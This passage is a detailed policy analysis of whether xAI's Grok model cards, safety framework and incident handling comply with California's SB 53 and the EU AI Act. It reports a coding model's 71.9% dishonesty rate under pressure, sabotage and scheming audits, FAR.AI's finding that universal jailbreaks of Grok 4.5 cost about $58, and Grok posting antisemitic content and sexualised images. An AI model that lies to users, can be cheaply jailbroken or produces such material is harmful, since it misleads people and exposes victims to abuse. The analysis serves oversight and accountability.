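SB 53 does not define a "substantially modified" model, and neither do xAI's frameworks, which are supposed to fill the gap. xAI comes closest in the December framework, where it says it may share benchmark results "upon new major releases" but doesn't explain what makes a release major.

The question matters most for Grok 4.6. xAI describes the model as extending Grok 4.5, and both models' pretraining data ends in January 2026, so they probably share a pretrained base. For Grok 4.6, xAI ran the supplemental training for longer, used data from as late as June, changed the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters during training) and had Grok 4.5 generate some of the training examples. xAI doesn't make clear in the card whether training continued from the finished Grok 4.5 or started again from the shared base.

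A sensible test of whether a modification is substantial would be whether the old model's risk summary is no longer accurate for the new one. If the summary is still accurate, another report adds little, and requiring one for every adjustment would produce so many that few people would read them. By this standard Grok 4.6 was a substantial modification, because its score on one multiple-choice test of hazardous hacking knowledge rose from 83% to 90% and xAI advertised greater autonomy. xAI was therefore right to publish a card, whatever criterion it used.

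Some changes that matter for safety might not trigger the duty. According to Nolan, xAI responded to problems with Grok's behaviour in July 2025 by changing its prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and published the details on GitHub. xAI counts such instructions among its safeguards, but they are not part of the trained model, so a developer could probably weaken them without having "modified" a frontier model under SB 53.

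Grok 4.3 looks more like a new model than a modified one. Vercel describes it as having an improved architecture at the same scale as Grok 4.20, and changing the architecture usually requires substantial new training. Either way, it would need a report if it passes the compute threshold.

Whether that condition holds is uncertain, particularly for Grok 4.5. xAI calls Grok 4.5 the first release of a new model family, so its compute does not automatically include the compute xAI used for Grok 4. The Grok 4.6 card describes the family as "1.5T-scale", presumably meaning 1.5 trillion parameters, and refers to mixture-of-experts components. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a fraction of the parameters are active for any one token.

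A common rule of thumb puts pretraining compute at six operations per active parameter per token. In the training-data disclosure that accompanies its December framework, xAI mentions datasets of up to tens of trillions of tokens for its earlier models. If Grok 4.5 trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would need about 560 billion active parameters for pretraining alone to exceed 10^26 operations. That is more than a third of its total parameters, a high share for this kind of model. Supplemental training and reinforcement learning also count towards the threshold and could make up the difference, but xAI hasn't disclosed how much of either it used.

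xAI could therefore argue that Grok 4.5 is not a frontier model and never needed a transparency report. The argument would be awkward. xAI called Grok 4.5 its most intelligent model yet, and its framework applies to its "frontier AI models, such as Grok". Neither statement is a compute figure, though, and the statutory test depends on compute alone. A regulator with access to xAI's training records could settle this quickly. Outsiders can't, and the charge that the Grok 4.5 card was late depends on it.

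A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill refers to "a transparency report for each released model". This supports expecting a report with every significant release from a covered developer, but it can't override the enacted definition.

### What the cards contain

The table compares the Grok 4.20 card and the latest versions of the Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cards with the eleven required items. The last four items are the summaries that large developers must provide.

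| Required item | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Yes | Only through links | Only through links |
| Way to contact the developer | Yes, an email address | No | No |
| Release date | No | No | Only the card's own date |
| Supported languages | Yes, with a partial list | No | No |
| Kinds of output | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
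| General restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes, except nuclear and radiological | Partly, with no mention of the framework | Partly, citing the framework for biology and chemistry |
| Results | Yes | Test scores, with a verdict only on biology and chemistry | Test scores, with a verdict only on biology and chemistry |
| Third-party involvement | Thin | No | Thin |
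| Other steps under the framework | Partly | Safeguards, with no mention of the framework | Partly |

The Grok 4.20 card appears to have been written to follow the statute. Its paragraphs headed "Supported languages", "Supported output modalities" and "Intended uses and restrictions" closely match the statute's list of required contents. The only basic item it clearly omits is the release date, which would show whether the card was late.

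Three months later, most of this structure had disappeared. xAI states that the Grok 4.5 card's primary purpose is "to detail the capabilities" of the model and to show where it is most useful. That purpose doesn't in itself violate SB 53, which accepts any larger document that contains the required information. But the card has no contact details, release date or list of supported languages. It names six languages in the description of a refusal test, but this doesn't show which languages the model supports.

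These omissions are small (customers can find xAI's website without help, for example), and a regulator might not think any one of them worth a case on its own. But the basic items are the easiest part of the law to comply with, and xAI had already included most of them in April. It could also have put the missing details in a launch announcement, but the statute describes a report that contains "all of the following", and information spread over several web pages may not count as a report. Any separate transparency report for Grok 4.5 would meet the duty only if it was clear and conspicuous on xAI's website.

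The missing risk assessments matter more, particularly on loss of control, which is part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. For Grok 4.20, xAI devoted a section to this risk. It ran an automated audit that put the model in scenarios designed to elicit sabotage, including against xAI, and had outside evaluators look for deception and scheming. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards report no sabotage audit and contain no conclusion about loss of control. They do include short tests of honesty and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) under the heading "Behaviors".

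Yet loss of control is one of four risk areas in the June framework, which applied to both models. xAI tested how well the models could automate the training and evaluation of new versions of themselves, and presented strong results as a benefit to research. A model that can do more of its developer's research could also do more for itself if it escaped oversight, so a risk summary should address this risk.

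The later cards improve on the Grok 4.20 card in one respect by adding refusal tests on nuclear and radiological questions, which SB 53's definition also covers. Unlike the Grok 4.5 card, the Grok 4.6 card ties its biology and chemistry tests to the framework by name, making clear that xAI carried out those assessments "pursuant to" the framework, as the law requires. It does not do this for its hacking tests.

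The law requires disclosure of the "extent" of third parties' involvement. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI states that unnamed evaluators tested an early version of the model for refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and separately audited it for deception and scheming. It does not report what they found. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI credits outside firms with running coding and office-work benchmarks but does not mention any outside assessment of catastrophic risk. If there was none, xAI could have met the requirement with a sentence saying so.

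The Grok 4.6 card mentions unnamed evaluators who tested an unrestricted version for hacking ability, and credits Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, with running the nuclear and radiological refusal test. The card thanks 14 evaluation partners by name, but not LatchBio, which tested the model on biology. SB 53 doesn't require names, and evaluators may have good reasons to stay anonymous. But the "extent" of their involvement should include at least how much time and what access they had and which risks they examined, and the card gives only the access and the general subject.

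The last item, other steps under the framework, has become more demanding because of a promise xAI made in June. Under its framework, xAI can now release any model only after formally deciding that each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable with a margin of safety. This decision is the framework's most important step before a release, but neither the Grok 4.5 card nor the Grok 4.6 card mentions that xAI made it.

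## Does xAI keep to its own framework, and are its safety statements accurate?

There is no clear public evidence that xAI has broken its framework since SB 53 took effect, but xAI has published too little for outsiders to confirm that it has complied. Its one well-documented breach came in August 2025, four months before the law applied. xAI's claim that Grok 4.6 scores below thresholds in its framework is its most doubtful safety statement, because the published framework contains no thresholds. Outside testers found Grok 4.5's safeguards much easier to defeat than xAI's figures suggest, although this doesn't necessarily make those figures misleading.

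### How SB 53 makes a voluntary promise binding

Before SB 53, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. The law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that promises not to release a model that fails a certain test can be fined if it releases one.

The law also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about their compliance with their own frameworks.

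Many errors fall outside this ban. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 lists scores of 38.4% for the model and 40.7% for a rival, Claude Opus 4.8, on a test of online research. It lists the same two figures for an unrelated test of prediction from databases. A month later, xAI put the research scores at 85.3% and 84.8%. The original research scores were probably a copying error, but even a deliberate misstatement would not violate SB 53, because skill at online research has little to do with catastrophic risk.

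The exception for statements made in good faith applies only if the statement was also reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim is not protected. Because the exception covers only statements, a company that exceeds a firm limit by honest mistake has still failed to comply with its framework.

Whether xAI kept to its framework depends on which version was in force when it released a given model. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) replaced the December version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), on 30 June, eight days before Axios reported the launch of Grok 4.5. That replacement ended the December version's limits on restricted queries and dishonesty, which were therefore legally binding for only six months and never applied to the release of Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6.

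### The Grok Code Fast 1 case

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, already included the 50% limit on dishonesty in MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) came out six days later, for a model designed to write software. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the card gave the model's dishonesty rate as 71.9%.

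AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of AI companies, pointed out the violation, and The Information reported it the week Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of trying to break its policy "quietly". The accusation is only partly fair, because xAI did publish the score. But according to the critique, xAI never directly acknowledged that the score was over the limit.

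The closest thing to a reply from xAI is its argument in the card that the model had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4 and so posed a low risk overall. xAI also said that it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so the MASK result was not a serious concern.

The first argument is reasonable for misuse, but the second is weak because Grok Code Fast 1 has more ways to act on a deception than a chatbot does. By xAI's own description, it works inside a program that lets it read files, edit them and run code. xAI has since built a test of whether coding agents falsely claim to have done work, which suggests that it now considers honesty relevant to coding. In any case, the limit had no exception for coding models.

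xAI broke a promise without breaking the law, because SB 53 was not in force. If the same thing happened today under the same framework, xAI would probably violate the duty to comply with it but not the duty to be accurate, since it published the true score. Its one defence would be the December framework's statement that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks "identified by a particular benchmark". xAI's example was a release to trusted parties that would help cyber defenders, so the passage fits an ordinary product launch poorly, but its wording is loose enough to make the outcome uncertain.

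The breach may also have continued into 2026. In December, xAI wrote of "maintaining" a dishonesty rate below the limit, and it applied the framework to its AI models in general. If xAI was still offering Grok Code Fast 1 in January and had not lowered the rate, it was exceeding a limit that had just become binding. xAI could answer that SB 53 requires frameworks only for frontier models and that this model was too small to be one.

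OpenAI has faced a similar accusation under SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog accused the company of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Such a dispute can arise only when a developer has published a category that a model can be seen to reach, and xAI's current framework has none.

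### The biology and chemistry limit

The table compares three models with the December limits. Only the first of them had to meet those limits.

| Model | Framework at release | Restricted or dangerous biology and chemistry queries answered (limit: 5%) | Dishonesty on MASK (limit: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | December 2025 | No figure | 27%, on a modified version and in one of two modes |
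| Grok 4.5 | June 2026, no limits | 2.1% biology, 3.3% chemistry | 0.67%, on a regraded version |
| Grok 4.6 | June 2026, no limits | 0% biology, 0% chemistry | 1.90%, on a regraded version |

For Grok 4.20, xAI reports only that its input filter "refuses almost all direct requests" about restricted biology and chemistry. That phrase would naturally describe a 1% answer rate, but it could also describe 6%, which would be over the limit. It also leaves out indirect requests. The model may well have passed easily, since it had a violation rate of 0.00 on a broader set of several thousand harmful prompts. But xAI had promised a specific result on a specific set of questions, and the model card doesn't show whether it achieved that.

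The figures for Grok 4.5 are better. xAI reports that the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry queries. If every query it didn't refuse counts as answered, it answered 2.1% and 3.3% respectively. Both rates are under 5%, and so is any weighted average of the two.

It is unclear whether the December limit referred to the queries described in the Grok 4.5 card. The limit applied to the private set that xAI had built with SecureBio. In the card, xAI describes two internal sets, Autointent-Bio and Autointent-Chem, which contain benign and dangerous queries that people wrote or software generated. These could be the same queries under a new name, or a successor to them, but xAI does not mention SecureBio there.

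The change from "restricted" to "dangerous" may matter because a set of queries with obviously bad intent would be easier to refuse. In December, xAI defined restricted topics mostly by subject, so a question about certain laboratory methods was restricted even if the user seemed to have an innocent purpose.

SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 also reports results from BioUseBench, an internal xAI test. The most severe questions in the test are not malicious, but the answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. Grok 4.5 refused 83.3% of these questions and Grok 4.6 refused 90.7%, which leaves 16.7% and 9.3%, both well over 5%. However, xAI ran most of the tests in this part of the card without its production safeguards, and its filters might have blocked many of the questions that the models did not refuse.

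xAI measured Grok 4.5's refusals with all safeguards on, but for Grok 4.6 it says the runtime filters operate only on "some deployment surfaces". A customer who uses the model through a route without filters might see fewer refusals than the headline figures suggest. The December limit was a condition for deploying a "system", which arguably required xAI to test each route separately.

xAI also doesn't disclose how many questions it used. A refusal rate of 96.7% could mean 29 refusals out of 30 or 290 out of 300. With 30 questions, a model that would answer 5% of such questions in the long run would do at least this well more than half the time. With 300 questions, it would do so only about 11% of the time.

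Grok 4.5 probably met the old limit on the questions xAI chose, but it is much less certain that it would have done so on questions about restricted topics in general. Grok 4.6's perfect scores strengthen the case that Grok 4.5 met the limit on xAI's questions, but they do not settle whether it would have met it more broadly.

### The honesty limit

xAI released Grok 4 before adopting any limit, and the model scored 0.43 on MASK, meaning it lied in 43% of cases. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 scored 0.27 and suggests that the improvement may come from better instruction-following. Both scores are below 0.5, so Grok 4.20 met the only MASK limit that SB 53 has made binding on xAI.

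xAI used "a modified version" of the MASK questions without explaining what it had changed, although the limit referred only to MASK. The score also covers only one of the two modes in which xAI deployed the model. xAI reports no MASK score for the other mode, in which several copies of Grok work on a problem together, because the test has to override instructions that the copies depend on.

That is a sensible technical reason, but the framework required a passing score before deployment and made no exception for systems the test could not measure. xAI could respond that both modes use the same underlying model. A regulator might accept this, though the two modes differed on xAI's other tests. For example, user jailbreaks succeeded 2% of the time in the multi-agent mode and 1% in the other. The missing score is the closest thing in xAI's published documents to a breach of the framework since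 SB 53 took effect, and it would be a fairly technical breach.

Grok 4.5's score of 0.67% is about one-fortieth of Grok 4.20's, but the two scores measure different things. xAI now uses a version of the test called MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a false answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a good case for this change, because many MASK scenarios give the model a role, and critics had complained that the original test mostly measured whether a model follows instructions.

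But regrading makes it impossible to apply the old limit. xAI has not published a score for Grok 4.20 under the new grading, or for Grok 4.5 under the old one. If Grok 4.5 often told lies that the new grading does not count, its score under the old grading could have been above 50%. I know of no reason to think it was that high, and the trend from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 suggests it was lower.

In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI describes the model's MASK score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". This is accurate under the June framework but would have been wrong under the December one, which explicitly made MASK a pass/fail condition for deployment. xAI removed that condition eight days before the launch, so a worse score would not have obliged it to withhold the model. Grok 4.6's dishonesty rate was nearly three times as high, at 1.90%, and this had no consequences under the framework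 either.

### Whether Grok is "below a human professional" at hacking

In December, xAI said that its models "remain below the offensive cyber abilities of a human professional". The statement concerns catastrophic risk, so the accuracy duty applied to it from 1 January 2026.

Grok 4.5's score on CyberGym seems at first to contradict the claim. In this test, an agent has to reproduce crashes and build working exploits for known software vulnerabilities. Grok 4.5 succeeded in 80.4% of cases without its usual safeguards, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and about three points behind the best models. (In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI gives Grok 4.5's score as 79.0% and doesn't explain the difference.)

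CyberGym shows that Grok 4.5 is good at an important part of an attacker's job. It doesn't show whether the model could break into a defended network, where an attacker has to find a way in, link several exploits together and avoid detection. xAI also gives no human score for comparison. A model that scores 80% on CyberGym could be better or worse than a professional at a complete attack.

The timing also protects xAI, because the December claim was about its "current models" and xAI had dropped the claim by the time it released Grok 4.5.

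Grok 4.20 is a better test of the claim, because xAI released it while the December framework was in force. Its success rate on the hacking challenges in Cybench was 53%, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI concluded in April that the model did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk because it did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities". That compares the model with other AI models, whereas the December claim compared xAI's models with people. If every leading model overtook human professionals at the same time, each could still pass the April test.

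The same card casts doubt on the basic refusal policy that xAI justified with this claim. Even without jailbreaks, Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out openly malicious tasks such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Many of the tasks are unrelated to catastrophic risk, and xAI did not mislead anyone, because it disclosed the result. But 30% is a high failure rate for xAI's main defence against cyber misuse.

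Some of xAI's later claims are better supported. It says Grok 4.6's gains over Grok 4.5 are concentrated in defensive work, and its figures mostly support this. The score on a test of fixing insecure code rose by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points on a test of exploiting web applications and 0.7 points on CyberGym.

### The claim that Grok 4.6 is below xAI's thresholds

In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI claims that the model scores below capability thresholds that its published framework does not contain. This claim is the statement most likely to cause xAI trouble under the accuracy duty, because it concerns both catastrophic risk and the framework, and readers would naturally take it as reassurance that the model had passed a test.

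If xAI has thresholds in an internal document, the claim about the model could be true even though the description of the published framework is wrong, and a regulator might treat the error as careless drafting. If xAI had no thresholds when it wrote the card, the statement would be hard to call reasonable. A regulator could find out by asking xAI for the thresholds and the date it set them.

xAI also draws a conclusion from the comparison: that the model offers "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". But the model's score of 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test is three times the human baseline of 22% that xAI listed in its April card for Grok 4.20. A model that scores so far above the baseline could plausibly help a trained person.

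xAI noted in April that such baselines probably underestimate experts working in their own specialty, and answering questions about experiments is different from carrying them out. xAI's conclusion could therefore be correct, but the published scores do not support it very well, and the thresholds that were supposed to justify it are missing.

### What independent testers found

xAI wrote in the Grok 4.5 card that the model "stays robust" against jailbreaks, complying with only 0.73% of the prompts it should refuse. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published 15 days after the card's cover date, gives a very different impression. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested Grok 4.5 and three other leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat each one's safeguards.

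FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts through automated tools. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning those that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. Grok 4.5 was the weakest of the four:

- An attacker could find a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested for about $58.
- For hacking alone, the cost fell to $24.
- For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times as much as for Grok.

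FAR.AI's hacking result conflicts with that of xAI's internal test, HackerBench. On that test, Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of harmful or dual-use requests, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5.5 and 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The most likely explanation is that HackerBench mostly measures how a model responds to ordinary requests, while FAR.AI measured how it responds to someone trying to defeat its safeguards.

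The 0.73% figure and the $58 figure can both be correct. xAI reports an average over many attacks, while FAR.AI searched for the attacks that worked best. Suppose that one jailbreak in 137 always worked and the rest always failed. The average compliance rate would be 0.73%, but an attacker who found the one that worked would get an answer every time. For catastrophic risk, the best available attack usually matters more than the average, so FAR.AI's measure is more informative.

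This does not make xAI's card misleading in the legal sense. SB 53 requires statements about safeguards to be honest, but it does not require the safeguards to be strong. xAI explained what its number measured and acknowledged "residual failures" that it would monitor and patch. The two groups used different prompts, and probably different standards for what counts as a harmful answer. FAR.AI's dollar figures depend on its own tools, and it describes its leaderboard as a floor, not a certificate of safety.

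The assessment would change if xAI had known of cheap universal jailbreaks when it wrote that the model "stays robust". An accurate average can still mislead if the company knows that the average leaves out the important result. FAR.AI says some components of its successful attacks were already public. In the June framework, xAI commits to testing its models against public and non-public jailbreaks, so it may have found similar weaknesses, but there is no public evidence that it did.

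Other tests gave xAI better results. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5 Labs, a security vendor, rank the newer Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models, with a security score of 93.31. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on LatchBio's biology test both at refusing disguised hazards and at completing routine work. These results don't contradict FAR.AI's, because the models and methods were different. They may mean that xAI has improved its safeguards since July.

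xAI's own figures for Grok 4.6 are mixed on this point. Compliance under its standard set of jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but compliance on StrongREJECT, a public test, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. FAR.AI's method applied to Grok 4.6 or 4.7 would be the most direct way to find out whether the weakness remains.

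## Which Grok incidents had to be reported, and to whom?

None of Grok's known incidents seems to have required a report to California. The sexualised images of late 2025 and early 2026 probably met the EU's definition of a serious incident. xAI may have had to report them to the AI Office, depending on which model was involved and when xAI put it on the market. Grok's prompt failures of May and July 2025 came before either duty applied. Reports under both laws are confidential, so xAI may have filed some that outsiders have not seen.

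### California's critical safety incidents

A "critical safety incident", as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it, is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury
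- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception category can apply before any harm has occurred. It excludes deception that a developer deliberately elicits in a test. It would cover, for example, a model that disabled the logging of its own work inside xAI, if this showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

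A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour requirement applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

The report can be short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law does not require the developer to give a cause or a remedy, and a developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can use the same form, but the Office has to review only developers' reports.

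### The EU's serious incidents

The AI Act's definition is much broader. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to, for example, a single death, serious harm to one person's health, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*).

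Commitment 9 of the Code's safety chapter, which xAI signed, turns this phrase into deadlines. The table lists those deadlines from the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), along with the closest duty under SB 53.

| Harm that the model's involvement led to | Initial report under the Code | Closest duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it is harm from a catastrophic risk |
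| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | 15 days, if weight theft results in death or injury, or the breach is harm from a catastrophic risk |
| A death | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from weight tampering or theft, loss of control or a catastrophic risk |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, but only for the categories in SB 53's list |

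The Code's deadlines start when the provider learns that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The provider must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. After a serious incident, the provider may also have to revise its Model Report.

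The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and to tell users how to report problems. A developer that follows the Code therefore can't avoid the deadline by not looking. xAI would have an especially weak excuse for not knowing about an incident on X, which belongs to the same corporate group.

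Little official guidance covers borderline cases. The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers the separate duty for high-risk AI systems, not reports under Article 55. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. If the Commission applies the same principle to model providers, they have less reason to withhold reports when in doubt.

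### The prompt failures of May and July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. The Associated Press's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025) reports that xAI explained the episode in a post on X nearly two days after the change.

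xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. xAI did not name the person responsible.

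No report was due because California had not yet enacted SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began only in August. California would probably not require a report of the same event today either. xAI's phrase "unauthorized modification" resembles the statute's wording, but the statute refers to model weights, which do not include prompts. Under the EU definition, a regulator would have to show serious harm or a breach of a specific obligation, and unwanted political commentary is weak evidence of either.

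The July incident was worse. xAI updated the code behind the Grok account at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and for the next 16 hours the account posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Some of this was unprompted. xAI paused the replies on the evening of 8 July. Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI posted a fuller explanation late on 11 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

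The update had brought outdated instructions back into use. xAI ran experiments to find out which ones mattered and identified three, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". It removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

Again no report was due, but the EU's duties began just 25 days later. A repeat today would come closer to meeting the EU definition than the May incident did. Antisemitic abuse can affect fundamental rights, but the Act refers to a breach of "obligations under Union law", so the AI Office would have to identify which obligation was breached. The most plausible one is X's duty to assess and reduce such risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. SB 53 would still not apply, because its list of reportable incidents does not include offensive posts.

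### The sexualised images

In December 2025, xAI gave all users of Grok on X tools to generate and edit images, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Euronews (2026) reported that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real women and underage girls within weeks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

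xAI responded in stages. In early January it said it was working to fix flaws in the tool, according to Dawn's *EU says 'seriously looking' into Musk's Grok AI over sexual deepfakes*. It then stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. In mid-January it announced changes to the Grok account, as Deccan Herald's *EU opens investigation into X over Grok's sexualised imagery, lawmaker says* reported, that were meant to stop users from editing images of real people in revealing clothes.

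Virginia alleges that X's January statements about these changes were "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. The company said in November 2026 that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, during this episode, but it probably did not require a report. The only reportable category that could plausibly apply is harm from a catastrophic risk. The images harmed far more people than the statute's threshold of 50, and severe psychological harm might count as "serious injury", which the statute does not define. But the harm has to arise from a single incident, and these images came from a very large number of separate requests.

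The bigger obstacle is that the model must have done one of the things the statute lists. Producing sexual images of children is a grave crime, but it isn't on the list, and Grok did not escape anyone's control, since it did what its users asked. The omission reflects the law's purpose, as the legislature's findings gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of the risks it had in mind.

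The EU definition fits much better. The Code expressly includes mental harm, and OECD's *EU Criticizes and Restricts Grok AI for Generating Sexualized Images* (2026) records psychological harm to victims and violations of their rights. Making a sexual image of an identifiable person without consent may also breach EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

In January, the European Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* that the risks "seem to have materialised, exposing citizens in the EU to serious harm". That statement concerned X's duties as a platform and is not a finding under the AI Act. Still, it would be odd for the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, to conclude that the harm was not serious.

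If the duty applied, the Code gave xAI 15 days from learning of the harm to file an initial report. On 5 January a Commission spokesman publicly called the images illegal, and xAI had already said it was fixing the tool, so the report was due by about 20 January at the latest. It was due earlier if xAI learned of the harm sooner. New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned that Grok was prone to producing such images, but Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that the state's press release does not date the warnings. Warnings that Grok might cause harm also would not by themselves show that xAI knew it had done so.

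If Virginia is right that users could still make the images elsewhere, xAI had not resolved the incident in January and would have had to send the AI Office further updates every four weeks.

### Whether the image tool belongs to a systemic-risk model

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 with far more computing power than the threshold at which the Act presumes such risk. But the images may have come from a separate image model, and outsiders do not know how much computing power xAI used to train it.

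Even then, one of xAI's language models may have been involved. Virginia's lawsuit quotes published prompts that told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. These instructions suit a model that reads a request and decides how to respond. If a Grok language model did this and passed the request to an image generator, it was at least indirectly involved, which is enough under the Code.

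xAI also can't argue that it never placed the model on the market because it supplied only a finished chatbot. A model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system that it offers to others, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

xAI could argue instead that the harm had nothing to do with advanced capabilities. The AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and much weaker software can undress a person in a photograph. This is a reasonable argument about which risks xAI must assess in advance. It is less persuasive on reporting, because the definition of a serious incident does not mention systemic risk. The definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and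 Grok produced these images by the million.

xAI has a better defence in the Act's transition period. Article 111(3) gives providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply, and Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the image tool relied on Grok 4, or on a later version that legally counts as the same model, xAI may have had no binding duty to report. This defence would be awkward because xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, including Commitment 9, on 31 July 2025. But the Code is voluntary, and breaking a commitment in it does not automatically breach the Act.

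On balance, xAI should have reported the images to the AI Office, and a cautious provider would have reported them without waiting to settle these questions. If xAI didn't, it is much less certain that it broke the law, with the odds closer to even. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the EU has banned AI systems for "nudification" and for generating child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026. The ban applies whether or not a model has systemic risk.

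The best-documented later incident is an outage that affected Grok and companies that use xAI's computing infrastructure. xAI apologised for it in September 2026 (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). An interruption of service is not a critical safety incident under SB 53. In the EU, it would be a serious incident only if it led to one of the listed harms, and there is no sign that this one did.

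### Posts on X compared with formal reports

xAI explained both prompt failures well within the 15 days that the Code allows for most harms. The table compares the passages of its posts that the press quoted with the Code's requirements for a full report.

| Required by the Code | Post of May 2025 | Post of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of the incident | Start | Start and duration |
| Harm and people affected | No | Apology to "many", without details |
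| Model involved | Only the Grok account | Only the Grok account |
| Chain of events | Partly | Yes |
| Root cause | Partly, without who or why | Yes, with the instructions responsible |
| Response | Yes | Yes |
| Recommendations to authorities | No | No |
| Related patterns and near misses | No | No |

The July post is a fairly good technical report. xAI tested its explanation by experiment and published the wording at fault, which is more than SB 53 would have required.

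The most serious gap is the lack of any discussion of patterns across incidents. The Associated Press reported that in February 2025 Grok had received instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Trump, and that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking. The May and July incidents also involved faulty instructions, and the July update came less than eight weeks after xAI had promised stricter review of its prompts. A post on X can omit whether that review took place and, if so, why it missed the problem, but a formal report should have addressed both questions.

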